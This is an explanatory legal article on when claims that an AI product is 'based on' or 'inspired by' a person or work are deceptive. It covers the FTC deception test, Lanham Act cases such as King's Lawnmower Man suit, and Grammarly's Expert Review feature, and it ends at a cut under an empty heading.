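# When "trained on", "based on" and "inspired by" mislead: claims about the sources of AI systems and their outputs

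## What a claim about an AI's sources says, and when the law calls it deceptive

A source claim is a statement that an AI system, or something it produced, derives from a named person, work, dataset or model. "This assistant is based on Dr Lee's work" is an example. Companies make such claims on product pages and in app stores, and chatbots produce them when users ask where an answer came from. Source claims matter because people who trust the source may also trust the AI. Someone who would take Dr Lee's advice on a knee injury has a reason to take the assistant's too, if the assistant is connected to Lee in the way they suppose. But "based on" can describe several connections, and the reader has to guess which one the company means.

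Suppose Lee is a well-known sports physician and the sentence appears above the chat window of a paid health app. The sentence can mean at least five things.

| Reading | What has to be true | A case where only this reading is true |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learned from text that Lee wrote. | Lee's papers sit among trillions of other words in the training data. The app never looks them up, writes in a neutral voice, has no dealings with Lee and gives advice she rejects. |
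| Retrieval | The system fetches Lee's writing while answering and places it before the model. | The app fetches Lee's only paper, which came out after the model's training ended and which she has since retracted. The voice is neutral and Lee knows nothing of the app. |
| Style | An instruction to the model asks for Lee's manner. | A copywriter who once heard Lee lecture describes her manner to the model: short sentences, a question at the end. Lee has published nothing, and she would dispute the advice. |
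| Endorsement | Lee took part in making the product, or approved it. | Lee, who has published nothing, takes a fee for the use of her name. The company changes nothing in the app, and she would disagree with much of its advice. |
| Prediction | Lee, asked the same question, would give the same answer in substance. | The app gives textbook advice on sprained ankles, and so would Lee. The company has used nothing of hers and never contacted her. |

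The facts in the middle column are of different kinds. Whether a developer trained on Lee's papers is a fact about the past that only people with access to the training data can look up. Retrieval may happen for one answer and not for another. The style reading depends on a few lines of instructions that the company can read. To check endorsement, one would ask Lee or look for a contract. The prediction reading concerns an answer that Lee never gave, so nobody can be sure of it without asking her the same questions and comparing her answers with the system's.

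The cases in the right-hand column show that no reading follows from another, though they are contrived and real products often satisfy two or three readings at once. A model that learned from Lee will not necessarily answer as Lee would, though the inference from training to prediction is tempting. How weak that inference is depends on what training does to a text.

### How a person's work gets into an answer

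A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text, and its output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the developer sets the weights by running the model over an enormous collection of text and having it predict each next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that in fact came next, the error is −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. After each batch of text, the training program moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error:

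new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

Lee's papers enter the model as a few of these small movements. Millions of other documents move the same weights, and the final weights are the combined result. The training program doesn't label a weight with the papers that moved it, and the weights used to answer a question about ankle sprains are also used for questions about contract law. When a user asks a question, the model computes its answer from the weights and the text it is given, without consulting the training documents. So even where an answer owes something to Lee, neither the answer nor the model contains a link back to her. A model will sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, which a person can recognise by comparing it with the original. Researchers can also estimate which training examples caused an output, using methods known as training data attribution,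 but these don't recover a stored record.

The share of the training data that comes from a source also matters. If Dr Lee wrote 40 papers of 8,000 tokens each, that is 320,000 tokens, or about one token in 47 million in a training set of 15 trillion. A company could truthfully say that its model learned from Dr Lee's work, but it could say the same of almost anyone whose writing is in the training set.

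Fine-tuning is further training, by the same procedure, on a smaller, chosen collection. The company behind the health app might turn Lee's books into several thousand questions and answers and train the model on those. It would then have much stronger support for its claim, read as a claim about training, because it picked the texts and can keep the file. It still couldn't tell whether the content of a particular answer came from the books or from pretraining.

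Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) leaves the model's weights unchanged. The company splits Lee's papers into passages and builds a search index over them. For each question, the system finds the closest passages, copies them into the prompt (the text the model receives) and asks the model to use them in its answer. The system can log which passages it retrieved for each question, but the log can't establish that the model used them rather than answering from its weights.

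A persona prompt, which takes the least work of the four techniques, is a standing instruction, usually invisible to the user, such as "You are Dr Lee. Answer warmly and briefly." The model then produces whatever text its weights make likely after that instruction. The imitation may be close if the training data included a lot of Lee's writing, but the model will still answer confidently as Dr Lee if the data included none.

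Developers combine these techniques freely. The company that writes the marketing copy also often rents its model from another company and has no access to the pretraining data, so it may not know whether its claim is true when read as a statement about training.

### The FTC's test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, polices advertising under section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. Its working definition of "deceptive" comes from the *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), a letter to Congress that drew together the agency's earlier cases over the dissent of two commissioners. Under this definition, a company acts deceptively if what it says, leaves out or does is likely to mislead people who are behaving reasonably in their situation. The misleading point must also be material,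 meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC (2016) restated the test in much the same words when it dealt with advertisements that pass for something other than advertising.

"Likely" means that the FTC doesn't have to find a customer whom the advertisement actually fooled. "Reasonably" excludes far-fetched interpretations, such as the FTC's example of the few people who may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A baker in Ohio can use the name without being deceptive. But a reasonable interpretation need not be the majority's, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. Where a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, "the seller is liable for the misleading interpretation". This is probably the most important rule in the document for a phrase like "based on", which has at least five such meanings, because a company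 can't defend itself by pointing to a true one.

The FTC judges what a message means by its net impression, which is what a reasonable consumer takes from the whole message, including the fine print. The 1983 statement quotes a court's description of this as considering "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". A message can therefore still be deceptive when part of it is literally accurate. In a case against the appliance maker Litton, the FTC considered an advertisement that reported a survey of service technicians and disclosed in fine print that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised. The FTC held that the fine print could not correct a headline that misdescribed who had answered the survey. It accepted another piece of fine print in the same case because that one qualified a point of limited relevance.

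A seller has no general duty to tell buyers everything useful, but it must disclose a fact if omitting it would make its other statements misleading. The FTC can often identify an implied claim from the advertisement itself, but sometimes it needs other evidence. In a case about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska, FTC staff argued that buyers would assume Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The Commission dismissed the complaint for lack of evidence that buyers assumed this. It added that the proof need not be elaborate, and that some testimony from outside the advertisement would be enough. If a claim about an AI system's sources is only implied, the FTC may likewise need some evidence that consumers infer it.

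The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because it reasons that a business wouldn't pay to advertise something customers don't care about. It presumes the same of claims that significantly involve health or safety, and usually of claims about a product's central characteristics. It is more careful with implied claims, but presumes they are material if there is proof that the seller meant to convey them. If people prefer advice that comes from Lee, the FTC doesn't ask whether her advice is any better, because consumers' preferences need no justification. Separately, an advertiser needs evidence for a factual claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation.

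The FTC has begun to apply the test to what AI systems produce as well as to how companies advertise them. In July 2026 it published for comment a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to the FTC (2026) announcement, the statement is aimed at companies that steer outputs toward undisclosed ideological ends. That is a different problem from the Dr Lee example, but two of the statement's points also apply to source claims. The law firm Steptoe, in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, reads the statement as extending deception law from statements about AI products to the design of the models. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that a company may not bury a disclaimer in its terms of service, and that the more a disclosure conflicts with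 what users reasonably expect, the more prominent and persistent it must be. The FTC also distinguishes design decisions from hallucinations, the false outputs that result from the technology's limits, which it does not regard as deceptive in themselves. A label that a company prints above its chat window is plainly a design decision, but it is harder to classify a connection to Lee that a chatbot invents in the middle of a conversation.

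According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the proposal also relies on data suggesting that consumers more than 90 per cent of the time accept AI answers without checking them. If that is right, few users will discover for themselves that a source claim is empty. How much of the proposal will last is uncertain. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, supported the parts that rest on settled section 5 principles and objected that others depart significantly from those principles.

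### False association and false advertising

Only the government can enforce the FTC Act, but private parties can sue under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, for false association or false advertising. False association covers uses of a name, symbol or false statement that are likely to confuse people about who is affiliated with a product, or who originated, sponsored or approved it. False advertising covers misrepresentations, in commercial advertising or promotion, of the nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin of goods or services. The endorsement reading of the Lee sentence falls under false association. The training and retrieval readings describe how the product works, so a plaintiff who disputes them would allege false advertising.

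For false endorsement, the kind of false association that concerns a person's apparent approval, a case note on JD Supra sets out what a federal court in New York required of a woman who said that a TGI Friday's commercial had used her name and persona. The plaintiff must show that the defendant:

- acted in commerce
- made a false or misleading representation of fact
- did so in connection with goods or services
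- was likely to confuse consumers about the plaintiff's sponsorship or approval of them.

The court found two of these missing and dismissed the claim. Other courts weigh a set of factors to judge the likelihood of confusion. Finnegan (2008), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the Third Circuit adopted such a test in a dispute with NFL Films over a television programme about the making of a video game. The confusion can also be about the person's family. When the family of the baseball player Roberto Clemente sued over Puerto Rican licence plates, IP Update reports, the First Circuit let the claim proceed partly because people might wrongly think that the family had endorsed the scheme or was earning money from it.

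For false advertising, the Second Circuit gave four elements in *Church & Dwight Co., Inc. v. SPD Swiss Precision Diagnostics, GMBH* (2016). The challenged message must be:

- false, either literally or by implication
- material
- placed in interstate commerce
- the cause of actual or likely injury to the plaintiff.

The Eleventh Circuit counts five elements, but the substance is close, and it too accepts an advertisement that is literally true and still misleading.

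A message is literally false if it states something untrue, or if its words and images, taken in context, unambiguously imply something untrue. A court can forbid such a message without asking how the public reacted. An impliedly false message leaves a wrong impression without being literally false. Courts have often wanted surveys or other evidence of confusion in these cases, though proof that the defendant set out to deceive can replace a survey.

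*Church & Dwight* involved both kinds of falsity in a statement that was correct by one measure. The maker of Clearblue sold a pregnancy test that also estimated "weeks". The test counted from ovulation, but doctors count from the last menstrual period, about two weeks earlier. A woman whom her doctor would call four weeks pregnant therefore saw roughly two on the display. The box mentioned the difference on its side panel, in type that the trial judge called "minuscule", and the television commercial showed the words "estimated weeks since ovulation" for two seconds. The appeals court held the original packaging and advertising literally false by necessary implication, since a reasonable buyer would assume that the test and her doctor were counting the same thing. It also found implied falsity, relying partly on internal emails. In one, the brand manager explained that the company couldn't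 join "weeks" and "pregnant" in its text, but the shopper would see both words in the pictured display and "put it together". The revised box mentioned ovulation on the front, but the court still found it misleading, this time on survey evidence.

A company could likewise rely on one sense of "based on Dr Lee's work" while its customers understand another.

The statute lets "any person" who is likely to suffer damage sue, but the courts don't take this literally. In *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a false advertising plaintiff must plead an injury to a commercial interest in reputation or sales that flows directly from the deception, as when misled customers take their business elsewhere. The plaintiff need not be a direct competitor. A consumer who bought a disappointing product because of a false advertisement cannot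 sue under the Act, and neither can a business that a supplier misled into buying inferior goods.

So a rival health app that loses subscribers could sue over the Lee sentence. Lee could sue for false endorsement if her name has commercial value and, under some states' laws, for violation of her right of publicity. A subscriber who paid for Lee's expertise and didn't get it has to rely on the FTC or state consumer law instead. Section 43(a) also doesn't cover every failure to give credit. In *Dastar* (2003), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to the uncredited copying of a work whose copyright had expired.

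### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European consumer law applies a similar test in different terms. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every fact in it is correct. It must also be likely to cause the consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made, which serves as the materiality requirement. The directive lists the matters that the deception may concern, including a product's main characteristics, its commercial origin and any statement or symbol about direct or indirect sponsorship or approval. A separate article covers misleading omissions, including material information that a trader hides or words unclearly. Since 2022 member states have also had to give consumers harmed by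 unfair practices access to remedies of their own, such as compensation or a price reduction, which the Lanham Act does not. The United Kingdom carried the directive's rules into regulations in 2008 and replaced those, from April 2025, with Part 4 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which keeps the concepts of the average consumer and the transactional decision. The main change is in enforcement, as the Competition and Markets Authority can now decide for itself that a company has broken the rules and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

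### The Lee sentence under the FTC test

In one plausible version of the facts, the company rents a general-purpose model whose pretraining data probably include some of Lee's papers, and uses a persona prompt to have it imitate her manner. The app doesn't look anything up, and Lee has never heard of it.

Without a disclaimer, the sentence makes an express claim about Lee's work and, very likely, an implied one about Lee. Some readers will take it to mean that the app consults her research, others that she helped to build the app or at least agreed to it. Both readings are reasonable, because experts do lend their names to health products and software commonly looks things up in a person's papers. Believing that Lee types the answers herself would be unreasonable, like believing that all Danish pastry is made in Denmark. Both reasonable readings are false here. The sentence is probably true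 if it means only that the app was trained on her work, but the company is still responsible for any other reasonable meaning that misleads.

The company could contest the endorsement reading. "Based on her work" is weaker than "by Dr Lee", and a biography may be based on someone's letters without readers assuming that the subject approved it. The FTC might want outside evidence of how consumers read the sentence, as it did over the Alaskan souvenirs, though a photograph of Lee beside the sentence would make such evidence less necessary. Materiality is easier to show because the claim about her work is express and concerns health advice. If the company charges more than similar apps without a doctor's name, the FTC could also use the price difference as evidence. On these facts the sentence is probably deceptive, and the false suggestion of retrieval may be enough to make it so without any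 finding on endorsement.

A typical disclaimer, such as "AI-generated content may contain errors. Not medical advice," would not change the result, even in large type, because it addresses the accuracy of the answers, while the false belief is about Lee. The disclaimers in the Clearblue commercial were small and brief, and they had the same defect because they never mentioned that doctors count differently. A better disclaimer would be "Dr Lee has no connection with this app. It does not consult her papers." It would still fail if placed in the terms of service, since reasonable consumers don't read them. If users see it only after paying, it may come too late, because in the FTC's view a deceptive first contact can break the law even when the buyer learns the truth afterwards.

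If the better text appeared directly beneath the sentence, in type of the same size and before any payment, it would correct both false readings. But the headline would then refer only to an unknown number of papers in somebody else's training data and an imitation of Lee's manner. A reader who saw both "based on Dr Lee's work" and "does not consult her papers" might reasonably conclude that the company had trained the model specially on her writing, which is also false. The FTC has long held that accurate text may not cure a false headline, so the company would do better to change the headline.

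The outcome is different if the app actually uses RAG to retrieve material from Lee's papers and answers from it. "Based on Dr Lee's work" then has a true and fairly natural meaning, and a prominent statement that Lee did not take part removes the most likely false one. Some users may still assume that the answers are what Lee would tell them. The FTC would probably need evidence on whether that assumption is reasonable once users know she had no part in the app.

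## The Lawnmower Man: a court separates "based upon" from "Stephen King's"

In 1992 the horror novelist Stephen King sued two film companies over a phrase almost identical to the one on the Lee app. The companies had advertised their film as "based upon" a short story by King and as "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man", which is called a possessory credit. King objected to both credits under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act. Judge Miner (1992) wrote the decision in *King v. Innovation Books* for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard the Clearblue case. The court let the companies keep the "based upon" credit but stopped them from using the possessory credit.

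### The story, the sale and the film

King's short story "The Lawnmower Man", written in 1970, is about ten printed pages long. Harold Parkette, a suburban homeowner, hires a new man to mow his lawn. The man is an agent of the god Pan and can move the mower with his mind. He undresses and crawls behind the mower, eating the grass. When Parkette calls the police, the man sends the mower through the house after him, and the police find Parkette's entrails in the birdbath.

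In 1978 King sold the film rights and let the buyer change the title, characters, plot and dialogue more or less freely. He would receive a share of the profits from any film "based upon" the story. Allied Vision, a British producer, acquired the rights in 1990 and licensed New Line Cinema to distribute the film in North America.

The film lasts two hours, and most of it is about virtual reality. A scientist, Dr Angelo, uses computer simulations to raise the intelligence of Jobe, a simple young man who mows lawns in the neighbourhood. Jobe becomes violent and gains psychokinetic powers. Shortly before the climax, he chases a neighbour, Harold Parkette, through Parkette's house with a running lawnmower and kills him with it. The police find the remains in the birdbath.

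King had no part in the screenplay or the film and approved neither. He learned of the project from a film magazine in October 1991, and his lawyer promptly told Allied that he didn't want a possessory credit. The companies used one anyway. They showed him the film only about four days before its release in March 1992, and a New Line executive had noted on a letter that the company didn't want him to see it before it opened. King rather admired the film and wrote to his agent that "the core of my story, such as it is, is in the movie", which the court later quoted against him. He first complained about the "based upon" credit on 20 May, eight days before he sued. The trial judge prohibited both credits, and the companies appealed.

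### Why the court treated the credits differently

The possessory credit was the easier question. The trial judge had concluded from testimony about film practice that such a credit normally goes to a producer, director or writer, and at a minimum to someone who was involved in the film or approved it. The companies pointed out that the other credits named the real makers, and that King had accepted possessory credits before on films where he had only approved the screenplay or film in advance. But he had no involvement in this film and had given no such approval, so the court held that he was likely to win on this credit.

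Because the credit was false on its face, King didn't need evidence that it had confused anyone, but he had some from hostile reviews. One critic said the next film would be "Stephen King's Grocery List". Another called this one King's latest film and further proof that he and Hollywood didn't work well together. A few reviews are weak evidence of what cinema audiences believed, but they show that critics blamed King for a film he hadn't made. Miner found them persuasive on both the confusion and the damage to King's reputation.

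On the "based upon" credit the appeals court disagreed with the trial judge, who thought that it "grossly exaggerates" the connection because the film-makers had dropped one scene from the story into an unrelated plot. The disagreement was about which of two fractions matters more:

share of the story used = story material in the film ÷ the whole story

share of the film that comes from the story = story material in the film ÷ the whole film

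The trial judge had relied heavily on the second fraction. The appeals court wanted less emphasis on it and more on the first, which is closer to how courts measure copying in copyright cases. King's own expert on film credits, the entertainment lawyer John Breglio, had described the industry's standard in similar terms. The court worried that, under the trial judge's approach, the credit could be misleading even if a film used substantially all of a story, simply because the film-makers had added unrelated material. Film-makers could hardly avoid adding such material when turning a ten-page story into a two-hour film.

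The court's test is whether the film "draws in material respects from a literary work, both quantitatively and qualitatively". If it does, a court should not treat a "based upon" credit as misleading unless there are "persuasive countervailing facts and circumstances". The opinion gives an example of a film that meets this test, but it doesn't define "material" or set a percentage. The film used the killing, which the court took to be the core of the story, along with Parkette's name and the birdbath. The two police officers had the same names in both works and spoke similar dialogue, the mower was red, and a line about "Pan pipes" recalled the mythology. The court accepted that the film left out several important parts of the story, but found the resemblances sufficient together.

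The court then looked for facts that would count against this conclusion and found none. King had hardly objected to the "based upon" credit until just before the lawsuit. Beyond Breglio's opinion, he offered no evidence that the public or the industry had misunderstood it. His other expert, a professor of English at Columbia University, thought that the film was not based on the story, but conceded at one point that the film contained "substantial" portions of it. The court also suggested that King could have complained if the companies had left the credit out.

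Both rulings concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court was judging who would probably win at trial. The trial never took place. According to Altimari (1995), in *King v. Allied Vision Ltd*, the parties settled in May 1993, and New Line agreed to stop using King's name in connection with the film. That included the "based upon" credit, although no court reversed the ruling that had allowed it. By then, hundreds of thousands of videocassettes on the market carried the credit in block letters on the front. New Line first sent out stickers that covered only the small print on the back. In 1994, after several more mailings, King's investigators still found forbidden references to him on 83 of the 111 cassettes they examined.

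### A true credit on a cut programme

King had also relied on *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies*, which the same court decided in 1976. The credit in that case was accurate, but the work had been cut. ABC had arranged to show six episodes of *Monty Python's Flying Circus* as two specials. Time-Life Films, the American distributor, cut 24 of the 90 minutes from the first special to make room for commercials and remove material that ABC considered offensive. The Python group's contract with the BBC gave nobody the right to alter a programme after recording. In one sketch, the edited version left out a mother pouring a bucket of water over the father, so he was dry in one shot and soaked in the next.

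Monty Python had written and performed what ABC showed. Judge Lumbard held that the group would probably succeed on copyright grounds. He held that it would probably succeed under the Lanham Act too, because a statement that is "technically true" can violate the Act if it "creates a false impression of the product's origin". Viewers new to the group would judge it by sketches missing their climaxes.

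The judges disagreed about the remedy. Judge Gurfein, concurring, thought that the credit was correct as far as it went and that the Lanham Act didn't protect artistic integrity. He believed a notice that the group had not approved the editing would remove any violation. The majority doubted that a few words could undo the impression left by a broadcast, because viewers had no complete version to compare it with and people who tuned in late would miss a notice at the start. Similarly, someone who receives a screenshot of a chatbot's answer may never see the page with the disclaimer.

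*Gilliam* supported King's case against the possessory credit, but Miner found it of little help with "based upon", because that phrase by definition refers to an altered work. Viewers expect a programme labelled "Monty Python" to be the group's own, but they should already expect changes in a work credited as "based upon" another.

It is uncertain how far courts would follow *Gilliam* today. Its reasoning borrows from the European idea of moral rights, under which artists can insist on credit and object to distortion of their work. In *AI, Artists, and Anti-Moral Rights*, Bambauer and Woods (2024) expect Congress to reject such rights over AI imitations, as it has mostly rejected them elsewhere. They count *Dastar* among the decisions that have narrowed the use of trademark law to protect them. The ruling on the possessory credit in *King* is probably safer, because it depends on whether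 King took part or approved, and section 43(a) expressly covers false suggestions of approval.

### What "material respects" could mean for a language model

Neither case involved software, so applying the test to language models is analysis rather than a court's holding. The comparison is awkward because a film is a fixed work, and this one drew on a single story, while a model draws on a very large number of texts and produces a new answer each time. Someone applying the test has to decide whether the model or the individual answer corresponds to the film. For a label above a chat window, the best match is probably the product's answers to its users' questions, taken together.

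Suppose the company behind the health app fine-tunes its model on all of Dr Lee's books. It can prove that it used the books in training, but the *King* test concerns what appears in the finished product. Under that test, training alone doesn't make the app "based on" the books, just as a film isn't based on a novel that the screenwriter read ten times but didn't use.

The company could get better evidence by listing 100 recommendations that are distinctive to Lee, asking the model relevant questions before and after fine-tuning, and counting how many of the recommendations appear in each set of answers. If the count rose from 15 to 70, the books would have made a large difference in quantity. Quality depends on which recommendations appear. If Lee's main contribution is a staged programme for returning to running after a sprain, and the model gives her warm-up tips but not the programme,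 its answers lack the core of her work. If the results were good for both quantity and quality, "based on Dr Lee's books" would have roughly as much support as King's "based upon" credit had. The model's many other sources would do little to weaken the claim, just as the film's virtual-reality plot did little to weaken King's credit.

Pretraining is a harder case. In the earlier example, Lee's 40 papers made up about one in 47 million training tokens. That share would settle the question under the trial judge's measure, but not under the appeals court's, which gives more weight to how much of Lee's work appears in the model's output.

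That amount may be very small, at least word for word. *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026) reports that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case brought by authors, found that Meta's model Llama would not reproduce more than fifty words of any plaintiff's book, even when prompted in ways designed to extract them. Fifty words is less than a tenth of one per cent of an 80,000-word book. But verbatim copying is too narrow a measure, since the court in *King* also counted names and events, and a model can often summarise a famous novel that it can't recite. A general-purpose model might well be able to reproduce the core of a work by a widely discussed author, but it may have learned that core from reviews and encyclopaedia articles. In that case, the link to the author's own text is weaker than it looks.

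The court didn't have to face a further problem. If the model can summarise one famous novel, it can summarise thousands, and "based on" would be equally true of all of them. People who see one author's name on a product will assume that the author has a special place in it. This looks like the kind of countervailing fact the test allows for. A company that relies on pretraining alone would therefore probably lose the argument, even if its model can describe the author's work quite well.

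The closest legal scholarship is also by Geddes, who writes about artists' rights to credit rather than film credits. In a 2025 draft of the same article, she discusses Kim Jung Gi, a South Korean illustrator who died in October 2022. Three days after his death, a developer released an image model that, by her account, was trained exclusively on Gi's work. She suggests attaching a notice to the model's images disclosing this training and stating that "Gi did not endorse this work". The notice would distinguish the use of Gi's work from his approval, as the Second Circuit did with the two credits.

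For models with billions of sources, Geddes considers requiring developers to disclose any copyright owner whose works made up more than half of the training data. She borrows the idea of a threshold from the Writers Guild of America, which guarantees credit to the first writer of an original screenplay who contributed more than 33 per cent of the final script. But she finds that a threshold misses the harm. In a conversation with her, Anthropic's model Claude reproduced the theory of contextual integrity without naming Helen Nissenbaum, the scholar who developed it. Nissenbaum's share of the training data must have been tiny, yet the answer depended on her work. The appeals court criticized the trial judge on similar grounds, since a small share of the whole is a poor measure of how much someone took from one author. Geddes would prefer to credit sources for each answer, though she acknowledges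 that they are hard to trace.

A product name such as "Dr Lee's Assistant" is closer to the possessory credit, and no amount of fine-tuning would make it true. Even a licence to use Lee's books might not be enough. King had sold the film rights on generous terms, but the buyers couldn't put his name in front of the title without his involvement or approval.

*Gilliam* is more relevant when the app retrieves a passage from Lee and presents a shortened version as her advice. For example, Lee might have written that patients should start walking on a sprained ankle within two days unless they might have a fracture. If the app leaves out the exception, it attaches her name to advice she did not give.

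## Grammarly's Expert Review: advice "inspired by" people who never gave it

In August 2025 Stephen King's name appeared on another product, again apparently without his approval. The writing assistant Grammarly had added Expert Review, a feature that used a language model to comment on paying customers' drafts under the names of well-known writers and scholars. Besides King, the names included the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the late feminist author bell hooks and many less famous journalists and academics. Grammarly does not appear to have asked any of them for permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*. Grammarly described the suggestions as "inspired by" the people named, a looser phrase than the "based upon" credit on *The Lawnmower Man*.

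### What a customer saw

Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist whose name the tool used, sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in March 2026. Her lawyers, Romer-Friedman and Berman (2026), in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc*, describe the screens in order:

1. The tool told the customer that it was "reading your text" and "finding experts to review your piece".
2. It named the experts it had found. One message read "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography that mentioned her investigative work and her time as a Pulitzer Prize finalist.
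3. Angwin's name appeared directly beside parts of the draft, with brief comments such as "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake".
4. If the customer clicked on a comment, a longer suggestion opened, with a note that it was "inspired" by the expert.
5. Another button let the customer insert sample text into the draft.

Bonifield (2026), a journalist who tried the tool, reports in *Grammarly's sloppelganger saga* that the names appeared with a checkmark like those on verified accounts. Casey Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it* (2026), found that customers couldn't choose a reviewer and could only click on topics the tool proposed. In his test, the name of the journalist Kara Swisher appeared in blue beside the text, and nothing next to it showed that software had written the advice. Another comment suggested opening a news story with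 sensory details, such as a chant echoing off glass towers. According to the note behind it, the suggestion was "inspired by John Carreyrou's Bad Blood", the journalist's book about the blood-testing company Theranos.

The sample text could be worse than the comments. In *Why I'm suing Grammarly*, Angwin (2026) describes how the tool, using her name, suggested a new opening for an article about hospital websites that sent patients' information to Facebook. It would have replaced the first sentence with a story about a patient called Laura, who did not exist. A reporter who accepted the suggestion would have put a fabrication into a news article, apparently on the advice of a journalist who considers this deceptive.

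In The Verge's interview *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*, Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, said the experts' names came "right from the popular LLMs" (large language models). He compared the process to asking a chatbot who would be most useful to comment on a draft, then having it use those people's most interesting works to produce feedback. On this account, a model chose the experts for each draft.

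### From launch to lawsuit

The feature attracted little notice until 4 March 2026, when *Wired* reported that it was giving advice under the names of dead professors. Two days later The Verge reported finding its own journalists in the tool, and Newton's column followed on 9 March. Superhuman, which was called Grammarly until October 2025, responded by letting experts opt out by email.

The dead couldn't opt out, and the living found it hard because Superhuman had published no list of names. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026) quotes an account by Kaitlyn Tiffany, a writer at *The Atlantic*, who pasted in many of her own articles, and others that a chatbot had invented, but the tool never showed her name. The Verge had already seen her name there, so a writer could test the tool at length and still not know whether it was giving other customers advice in their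 name.

On 11 March the company announced that it would disable Expert Review, and Angwin filed her suit. Mehrotra apologised on LinkedIn, acknowledging "valid critical feedback" from experts who thought the tool had misrepresented them. He later told The Verge that Superhuman had announced the withdrawal well before the lawsuit, but Bonifield and Angwin both place the two events on the same day. He also described Expert Review as a bad feature that very few people used, built by a small team, probably a product manager and a couple of engineers. The company may bring it back with experts who choose to take part.

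The case is before Judge John G. Koeltl in the Southern District of New York (Law360, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc*, 2026). As of late March 2026, the court had not certified a class, which it must do before Angwin can represent the other people named. Mehrotra had said the claims were "without merit" and that the company would defend itself.

### The disclaimer and the net impression

Superhuman did publish a disclaimer that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and did not indicate affiliation or endorsement. Accounts differ on where it appeared. Newton found it a few hundred words down a support page that opened with a promise of insights "from leading professionals, authors, and subject-matter experts". Bonifield saw it in the tool's side panel and thought it subtle. Mehrotra says that disclosures appeared at the top and bottom of the panel. All three may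 be right. Angwin's lawyers don't mention the disclaimer.

The net impression depends on where a notice appears, because one on a support page does little for someone already reading comments in the tool. It also depends on which false beliefs the notice corrects.

| What a customer might believe | What encouraged the belief | Whether the disclaimer corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| The expert is reading the draft. | "Finding experts to review your piece"; a name beside each comment | Only indirectly. It does not state that software wrote the comments. |
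| The expert agreed to take part. | The name, biography and checkmark in a paid service | Yes, if the customer notices it. |
| The expert would give this advice. | "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin"; the advice under her name | No. |
| The advice draws on the expert's published work. | "Inspired by", with a title and a link | No. |

Few reasonable customers would hold the first belief for long, because the subscription cost $12 a month and some of the experts were dead. The idea that Stephen King would personally mark a customer's essay is probably too far-fetched to count against the company.

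The second belief is much more reasonable, because people do license their names and AI companies ask them to. Bonifield notes that another AI company asked Wes Fenlon of *PC Gamer*, whose name was in Expert Review, for permission to do the same thing. Mehrotra told The Verge that Superhuman's own store now lets experts offer AI agents and share the revenue, although it had no such system when Expert Review began. Such deals are fairly ordinary, so a customer could reasonably assume that Angwin had made one. The disclaimer would correct that assumption if it was as prominent as Mehrotra says, but probably not if it was where Newton found it.

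Moving the disclaimer would not have corrected the third belief, that the comment was what Angwin would say. A customer could accept that she had no connection with Grammarly and still believe it. Angwin's example of the invented patient suggests that this belief was wrong. So does the advice under the name of Nilay Patel, The Verge's editor-in-chief, to add "emotional or stakes-based words" to a headline. Patel told Mehrotra that he had never said anything like it in more than 15 years as an editor. Mehrotra largely agreed with the criticism of the feature's quality. He said that it is really hard to work out how someone edits from their finished work, and that the feature would need the experts' participation to be any good. A few bad suggestions don't show how closely a model could reproduce a person's views under better conditions, but Superhuman was already selling the advice under the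 experts' names.

The fourth belief depends on what "inspired by" means. J.W. Brewer, commenting on Language Log, argued that the phrase conventionally signals that the person named has not authorised the product. He added that people in film and television understand "inspired by a true story" as looser than "based on a true story", but accepted that the public may not always know the convention. Another commenter objected that Grammarly had attached particular advice to particular people, which goes beyond acknowledging a general debt to authors. The objection seems right for this product, because customers saw "inspired by" only after clicking on a comment, when they had already seen the name, the biography and "Applying ideas from".

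Even in its loose sense, "inspired by" implies that something in the work led to the suggestion, and the evidence for that is poor. In The Verge's tests, many source links were broken or led to unrelated articles, and others led to archived copies of paywalled stories that contained no editing advice. The suggestion under Patel's name cited his podcast, *The Vergecast*, which is not about editing headlines. The Carreyrou suggestion has a more plausible link to its source, since *Bad Blood* may well use vivid detail, but so do many other works of narrative non-fiction. A court applying the *King* test to that suggestion would have trouble finding anything material that came from Carreyrou in particular.

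Under the FTC's test, Expert Review was probably deceptive about whose advice it gave, wherever the disclaimer appeared. It may also have been deceptive about the experts' participation, depending on how prominent the disclaimer was. A customer survey would be better evidence on both points than the screens alone.

### What Angwin has to prove

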